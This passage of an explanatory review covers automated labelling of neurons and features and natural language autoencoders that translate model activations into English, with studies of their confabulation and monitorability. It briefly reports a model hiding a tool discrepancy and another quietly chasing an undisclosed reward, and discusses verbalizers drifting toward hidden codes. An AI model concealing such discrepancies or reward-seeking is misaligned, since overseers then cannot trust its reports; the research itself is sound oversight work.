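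The labels did carry information, since their F1-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, against 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero, so a label that accurately described a neuron's strong activations scored lower if it missed the faint ones. Labels with higher original scores did no better (correlation −0.1), but all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

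Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's answers. If they don't, someone who wants to change how a model handles numbers has no reason to start with the neurons labelled "numbers". The researchers gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of some neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

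The researchers ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of the labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped the neurons with the highest-scoring relevant labels, then compared the effect with swapping the same number of random neurons. On most tasks the two effects were about the same. Swapping neurons labelled for numbers had more effect than swapping random ones, but far less than swapping neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones were active on the relevant words.

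The last comparison shows that GPT-2 had groups of neurons that played a causal role in these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely tied to the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Part of the problem may therefore be labelling single neurons at all. OpenAI had also warned that its labels described only which texts activate a neuron, not what effect the neuron then has, so the result is evidence against using the labels to infer a neuron's causal role more than against OpenAI's claims.

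Some labels are too vague to be clearly wrong. More than 30% of the labels in the collection include the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. Readers resolve these ambiguities without noticing, usually in whatever way makes the label fit the examples they are looking at.

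### From neurons to autoencoder features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label can fit them. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve this by producing features that each represent one concept, and researchers soon applied the same labelling method to these features. Running a simulator on every token was too expensive for so many features. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a cheaper procedure that could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with an open model. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000.

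The saving comes from giving the scoring model easier tasks. In *detection*, the model reads the label and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in the texts are marked, and the model predicts whether those words activate the feature. Both methods use examples from across the feature's range of activation, so a label has to account for weak activations as well as strong ones. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with the older simulation score.

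EleutherAI also found that labels written from only the strongest examples tended to be too narrow, while labels written from examples across the whole range described weaker activations better. The older procedure therefore encouraged narrow labels by writing them from the top 20 texts, and it failed to catch overly broad ones because it scored labels against random texts.

The newer scores still have trouble with broad labels. Detection uses 20 random texts that don't activate the feature, and few of these will contain a near miss such as "bus stop". EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. In fuzzing, the scoring model recognized almost none of the texts with wrongly marked words. In a more direct test, EleutherAI had a model write ten new texts from each of 300 labels. For a significant share of the labels, these texts did not activate the feature,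 either because the label left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

Some features make sense only in terms of their effects. One feature that EleutherAI examined was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, and the labelling model found no interesting pattern. The model was also given the next words that the feature made more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself". An accurate label would be that the feature promotes gendered pronouns, but this label would get a low score if it were judged by which texts activate the feature.

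### Scores that miss labels that are too broad or too narrow

How well a score detects a bad label depends partly on its formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The example uses pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" has perfect precision, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Only "pet" is perfect on both measures and on intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

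Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 formulas. They began with correct labels for neurons in image and language models. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they randomly removed half of the inputs that fitted it. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random inputs until twice as many fitted. To pass, a formula had to give the altered label a lower score than the original for more than 90% of neurons.

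| Scoring formula | Neurons whose score fell when the label was too narrow | Neurons whose score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled texts | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |

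The score that Bills and colleagues used works well on a representative sample of texts but poorly when half of the texts are the neuron's strongest examples. For example, suppose the "stop" neuron is active on 1% of all texts and another 1% use "stop" in some other way. The correlation for the broad label is then about 0.7 across all texts, compared with 1 in the ten-text sample. Anthropic's researchers used a related top-and-random score in two well-known studies of sparse autoencoder features, and that score failed the same test.

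Researchers also measure recall when they show people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels. However careful the people are, they cannot tell from these examples that "animal" is too broad a label for a neuron that responds only to pets, because the set leaves out pictures of other animals, which don't activate the neuron.

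EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, which failed the test for broad labels, as did the area under the ROC curve. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test detection or fuzzing, which use samples with a much larger share of activating texts than ordinary text has. But those samples also contain few near misses, so detection and fuzzing probably have a similar weakness.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, but it does seem to matter in practice. The team also took neurons whose function they already knew and checked how reliably each formula ranked the correct label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with evenly sampled inputs and 0.66 with top-and-random inputs. But sampling evenly takes a great many inputs to find enough activations. *Beyond Top Activations* describes ways to make such evaluations with human raters about 40 times cheaper,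 so cost is becoming a weaker reason to check only the strongest examples.

### High scores for untrained networks

A label can also get a high score when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomized copy:

- In one, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals.
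- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back.
- The third was the model as it had been before training began.

They also needed a case where labelling should fail, so they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, even when a word was repeated.

Llama 3.1, an open language model, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its randomized copies overlapped. In the case designed to fail, the scores were close to chance. The gap in scores between trained and randomized networks was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores distinguished trained from randomized networks well.

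One possible reason random networks can do this is that they still treat each word consistently. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active features *z*, so that x = Dz for some matrix *D*. A layer with random weights *W* turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues, who propose this explanation, also found in simple simulations that random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open which effect matters more.

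Many of the labels for random networks were therefore accurate. In the untrained copy, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly described this. Other labels described simple features in impressive terms. In a fully randomized network, one feature's strongest examples all contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only that label might conclude that the network had a concept of ownership or power.

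Another measurement by Heap and colleagues, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, did distinguish the trained networks from the randomized ones. Entropy is low when one token accounts for nearly all of a feature's activation. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the randomized models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and also had high-scoring labels.

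The experiment shows that high average scores are not enough to conclude that features reflect what the network learned, because a high score may mean only that words are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The experiment covers one family of models, and its main results use one labelling model.

### Testing against a null hypothesis

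*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making this comparison routine. In statistics, a null hypothesis is the default explanation that a researcher has to rule out, such as that a drug has no effect. For a claim about a trained network, the paper suggests a comparison with networks that have the same design but random weights, analysed in the same way. A finding then counts as evidence of learning only if random networks seldom produce one as strong.

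If a researcher analyses *B* random networks, the probability of so strong a result under the null hypothesis is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Heap and colleagues' overlapping scores would fail such a test. Retraining an autoencoder for every random network would take a lot of compute, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many other checks need only one extra pass through the model, or less.

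In a small demonstration in the paper, a version of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this somewhat better than guessing. The correlations come from testing many combinations at once, and a standard correction would remove them. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because it looks like evidence of learning until it is compared with results from another random network.

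A null hypothesis based on random weights tests whether training mattered at all, one based on a partly trained model tests whether the later stages mattered, and one based on shuffled labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in anything. The paper calls ruling out a random network a low bar. Doing so would not show that the broad label for the "stop" neuron is wrong, since a trained network may well have such a neuron and the label would still misdescribe it. It also would not help researchers choose between two incompatible explanations that both fit the trained network well.

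### What the scores favour

These scores measure how well another language model can make predictions from a label, on examples that the researchers have selected. They don't directly reflect whether the label appeals to people. Labels can fail this test, as the low scores for most GPT-2 neurons show. But two labels that lead to the same predictions get the same score, even if they differ in other ways, and the labelling model's habits determine which one it writes.

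Labelling models learn from human writing, so they tend to describe neurons using concepts that already have names, as a person would. EleutherAI found that its model's labels resembled those people wrote. OpenAI warned that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for, or behave in ways too complicated for a short description. The procedure still requires a short description, so such a neuron is labelled with the nearest familiar concept. The simulator is also a language model and is likely to interpret the label the same way the labelling model does, so their shared assumptions can go unnoticed. This is an inference from how the method works, and none of these studies measured how often it happens.

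These gaps can matter more when researchers optimize for the score. Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 look for counterexamples to its labels and revise them, which should also make the labels more accurate. They also started from random directions in GPT-2's activations and alternated between labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit the label's predictions. In the layer they examined, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. Such directions may be meaningful, but the procedure would favour a direction that is easy to describe whether or not the model uses it.

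Heap and colleagues describe a later project that generated several labels for each neuron and trained a smaller model on the highest-scoring ones. A model trained this way learns to write the kinds of labels that score well, which could include broad ones if the score doesn't penalize them. Nobody seems to have tested whether that happened.

Researchers also filter features when they choose which ones to study and publish. In Heap and colleagues' randomized networks, features that were active on only one or two tokens tended to have the highest scores, and the pattern was weaker in trained networks. Keeping only high-scoring features would therefore favour simple ones and leave out some of the complicated features that most need explaining. The list of candidate features also depends on the autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*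 (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu also examined ten interpretability papers and found that five used a score of this general kind to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. They chose the papers deliberately and a single person classified them, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

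### Labels as hypotheses

A reasonable defence of automatic labels is that researchers can use them to decide where to look and then run a proper experiment, without having to believe the labels. Huang and colleagues accept that the labels they criticized are useful for exploring ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands.

There is some evidence that labelling neurons with a language model works. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that lets a language model investigate image networks. The model proposes a label, creates or edits pictures to test it, observes the activations and revises the label. MAIA's developers used it on a network that classified dog breeds, where the background of a photograph could give a misleading clue. MAIA selected neurons that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier that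 used only those neurons did better on the test pictures than one that used all of them. The selection could have failed this test, and the result did not depend on whether anyone found the labels convincing.

Labelling methods have also recovered answers researchers knew in advance. Atkinson and Feucht report that a method called SASC found the correct description for 88% of a set of artificial text detectors, and for about 67% when the task was harder. They suspect the 88% figure is somewhat inflated, because the examples came from the same dataset as the correct descriptions.

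The defence is weaker when researchers use the labels without further experiments. A person investigating ten features can look for near misses, swap activations and compare the results with a random network, but someone who searches a million labels for the word "deception" and finds nothing has run no such test. If a relevant feature's label is too narrow or describes it in other words, the search will miss it, and the researcher can't tell from the labels alone that it exists.

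## Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English

A feature label describes one unit at a time, and only units that a researcher has already picked out. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that doesn't require picking out units first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe a whole activation in a few sentences of English and a second to reconstruct the activation from those sentences. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). If the second model can reconstruct the activation, the text must carry a lot of information about it. The text could still be false, and several researchers have since tested whether it is true.

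### From an activation to text and back

The method starts with one activation, *h*, which the model under study computes at one layer for one token. In most of the Claude experiments, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

1. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with *h*, so the activation enters the network as if it were a word.
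2. The verbalizer writes a description, *z*, of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor* is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads *z*, and a learned transformation turns its own activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*.
4. A program measures how far the guess is from the original.

The measure is the squared error, averaged over many activations:

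loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ‖h − ĥ‖² = (h₁ − ĥ₁)² + (h₂ − ĥ₂)² + …

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report results as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that does no better than guessing the average.

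The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring each output closer to the target activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely, because the error can't be passed back through a sequence of separate words as it can through continuous values. In Anthropic's versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description earns more reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

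The training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how this penalty compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token, *p*, with those it had before reinforcement learning began, *p₀*. In simplified form:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × Σ p(w) log(p(w) ÷ p₀(w))

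The sum runs over every possible next token *w*, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. A description in an unusual style therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to make up for the penalty.

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. Training them takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

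### Where the readable English comes from

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer could write gibberish, and the loss would still be low if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out, and in some of their early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up.

The researchers responded by adding a warm start, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each, describing which features a language model would use to predict the next word and what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. The verbalizer then learns to produce this analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis.

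Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what the activation represents by reading the text, without seeing the activation. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", it wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the story was moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. These are sensible remarks about the passage, and a model predicting the next word may well use some of this information, but Claude had no evidence that it does.

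Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study closely. The warm start alone explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Its style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasts through the rest of training.

The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator. Unlike that generator, it is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards text that helps rebuild a real activation. How much this training corrects the verbalizer's initial guesses depends on which errors lower the reward.

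The warm start and the penalty seem to keep the text readable. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They still expect that enough optimization pressure would eventually produce a code. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found something close to such a code in a toy setting, where small models processed artificial texts whose content was fully known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on wording that was false.

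### A warm start on false statements

To test how much the warm start matters, two researchers changed what Claude wrote and kept the rest of the training the same. They used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses their experiment at length.

In the simplest version, the researchers ended every one of Claude's analyses with a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run.

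The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the analysis itself, so that it would be harder to remove. One resulting description compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. Praise for Carthage takes up some of that space but doesn't help the reconstructor, because it is the same for every activation. Any other fixed opinion that the describing model adds to every description would probably disappear too.

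False statements about the text were much harder to remove. For this version, the researchers told Claude to work out the relevant features and then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model later split the trained verbalizer's descriptions into claims and judged each against the text. The table uses "true" for claims the researchers call "plausible", because they mean that a claim is true of the text, not that readers find it convincing.

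| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that started from false statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although the judge rated 99.3% of its claims untrue. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly truer, but made the normal NLA's claims less true, removing almost two-thirds of the true ones.

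The researchers suggest two reasons false text could work so well. First, the last token seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation, and Claude nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. A false statement about textiles is still about textiles, so a reconstructor can learn what kind of text usually leads to it.

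These figures come from one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for that model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. The two researchers report that 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61). The result for false warm starts may therefore not carry over to large models, but the comparison also supports the conclusion that a better reconstruction does not mean a more accurate description.

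### Whether confabulation rises with reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected further training to reduce confabulation, because deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims in their NLAs' descriptions was substantial and stayed roughly flat as training continued.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that it rose. They trained NLAs with Anthropic's recipe on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and counted a claim as confabulated if the original text contradicted it or did not support it. The same model, shown only the description, also counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

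An index combining confabulation and writing defects rose with the fraction of variance explained, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. The share of confabulated claims alone rose by up to 11 percentage points.

In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The activation may encode that a person's real name is being given, which any invented name would convey to the reconstructor. This explanation fits the training method.

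The descriptions became more useful at the same time. A judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In a harder test, the judge answered a question that two similar texts answered differently, such as who lent a book to whom. The researchers compared how likely it was to answer correctly with the right description and with the other text's description. On a logarithmic scale, this difference roughly doubled during training. A researcher who tracked only usefulness would therefore miss the rise in confabulation.

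The conflict with Anthropic's flat rate may come from differences between the studies:

- Anthropic's result is for Claude models. Lek and colleagues used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text for Anthropic's warm start, and a smaller Qwen model wrote it for Lek and colleagues.
- Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims in its detailed analysis of confabulation, and acknowledges that it sometimes put them in the wrong category.
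- Lek and colleagues left out predictions about the rest of the text and claims about hidden computation, which changes what a percentage refers to.

Lek and colleagues also applied their judge to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. It classified 93% of claims as confabulated for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. High rates are therefore not limited to the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves. The lower rates for the two larger models are consistent with confabulation decreasing with model size, but four models are too few to establish that. The rates were also measured only after training, so they don't show whether confabulation rose during it.

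Lek and colleagues argue that squared error is part of the problem, because it ignores some of the information in a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the description correctly says "horizontal". That rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so their average is zero, just as it was for all four directions. For activations of length 1, the lowest achievable error depends only on the length of this average, *μ*:

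lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies about halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the description "horizontal" to choose right. The reward sums the results over many noise levels, so any description that narrows down the possibilities can increase it.

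| Model | Confabulated claims, Anthropic's released NLA | Confabulated claims, retrained with squared error | Confabulated claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

With Flow-NLA, confabulation stayed near or below its level after the warm start, and accuracy at identifying properties of the text stayed within about a point of the ordinary method's. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were somewhat worse for Qwen and Apertus and better for Gemma. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most claims were still confabulated, and the new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

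All of these rates come from comparing descriptions with the text the model was reading, which is only a proxy for measuring faithfulness. For example, if the model had formed a mistaken idea about its user, a description of that idea could be faithful without being supported by the text. Finding such ideas is one of the main reasons to build an NLA. However, it is hard to defend an invented surname on these grounds, and if an NLA gets claims wrong that readers can check, they have little reason to trust the rest.

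### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the results follow from what the reconstruction test measures. A successful reconstruction shows that a text distinguishes an activation from others, but not that it describes the activation correctly. People can also identify things with incorrect descriptions. If someone at a party asks who the host is, "the man by the window drinking champagne" identifies him even if his glass contains apple juice.

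Denamganaï measured the difference in a draft paper, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. To decide which of two descriptions fitted an activation better, Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each description back into an activation, and chose the description whose reconstruction was closer to the original. The reconstructor has two advantages over any human reader, since it was trained alongside the verbalizer and its output is compared with the activation itself.

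For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. A language model then rewrote each description to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because only 35 conversations had usable alterations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 47.1% to 72.8%, and the true rate may be no better than chance.

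The geometry makes clear why one false word matters so little. The reconstructor's guess is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the guess by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is close enough for angles this small, the new error is about:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim adds about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average Denamganaï measured. Replacing the description with one of another conversation adds about 24 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees on average, so rewording a true description increased the reconstructor's error far more than making it false in almost the same words.

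The study could make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. Nobody can look up what an activation means, and Lek and colleagues found that most claims in this NLA's descriptions were confabulated. If "trademark" was also wrong, the test compared one false claim with another, and the correct result would be near 50%. The study also covers only one NLA, and all the altered claims concern the content of the conversation. It didn't test claims about what the model was planning, which matter most for oversight.

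Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions from the same NLA and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test isn't sensitive. When an activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The reconstruction stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when Dingeto hid their content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text.

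Some of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read facts directly from the activations, and their accuracy on specific facts was about a third of their accuracy on the general subject. The verbalizer has learned to write descriptions with names and quotations, so it may supply these even when the activation contains only a topic. These specific details are the least reliable part of the description, but they make it look like a close reading of the model.

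### The describer's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated where verbalizers get information that isn't in the activation. They studied two earlier methods for describing activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The study did not include NLAs.

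Li and colleagues first examined a standard test in which the describing model has to supply a fact related to the text, such as the currency of a country it mentions. They gave the same questions to a model that saw the text but not the activations. With Llama 3.1, this text-only model answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral, another open model, the text-only model scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A method can therefore do well on this test without revealing anything about a model's internals.

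Next, the researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the describer had not. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, and LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and the describer gave the stereotyped answers more often than the ones the model had learned. When the names, countries, foods and games were all invented, both methods scored zero on every question.

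Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, so that the describer had the facts about the invented people and the model whose activations it read did not. A faithful description should contain none of these facts, yet LIT answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses account for part of this, since each topic had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got credit if any of several outputs was right. The higher LIT scores are hard to explain by guessing alone.

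The failures may be partly due to information missing from the activations. When Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read such facts directly from activations, it was right only 18% to 38% of the time. So the describers sometimes produced answers even when the activations contained little relevant information.

An NLA could have the same problem, and it would be harder to notice. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so both store nearly the same information, and a fact the verbalizer adds from its own memory will usually look right. Reconstruction training should discourage additions unrelated to the activation, as it did with Carthage, but it has much less effect on additions that fit the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond the activation, though they expect this to be limited because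 the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole text.

They also tested their descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one task. They note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests can compare NLAs but can't show that reading activations was necessary.

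### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than believing each claim, and giving more weight to claims that appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Their data support both recommendations. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or details, and false claims were usually related to the subject. In the Korean example, the description cited a historical source from the right period that the passage did not mention. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

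These rules are useful, but the researchers derived them from claims about the text, which they could check. The rules may work less well for claims about what the model is thinking. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verbalizer writes every description and may repeat the same mistake. The BERT annotators often agreed for a similar reason.

The method has led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue for the model's Russian answer. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer early on and almost never mentioned other foreign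 languages.

This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English and paired with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such pairs. The search could have found none, so its success is good evidence that the theme of the descriptions was right, even if other details were wrong.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it was relying on an answer it had already worked out. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, also showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the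 mismatch but had not planned to deceive. NLAs have also helped automated auditors identify an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

### Steering with edited descriptions

An NLA also makes it possible to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the description already referred to a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", and the reconstructor converted both versions into activations. The difference between these, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the model:

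new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

When α, which sets the strength of the push, was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

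The edit may have worked simply because it contained the word "mouse", which made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not name any number for the model to repeat. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but told it in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. Odd answers became much more common, and a random push of the same kind had less effect.

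However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. They interpret the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the push acts much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not whether it encodes a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

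Steering also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor can turn English into activations that have the intended effect. Steering might work just as well if someone edited an invented detail in the description. A useful control would be to edit claims known to be false and compare the results.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

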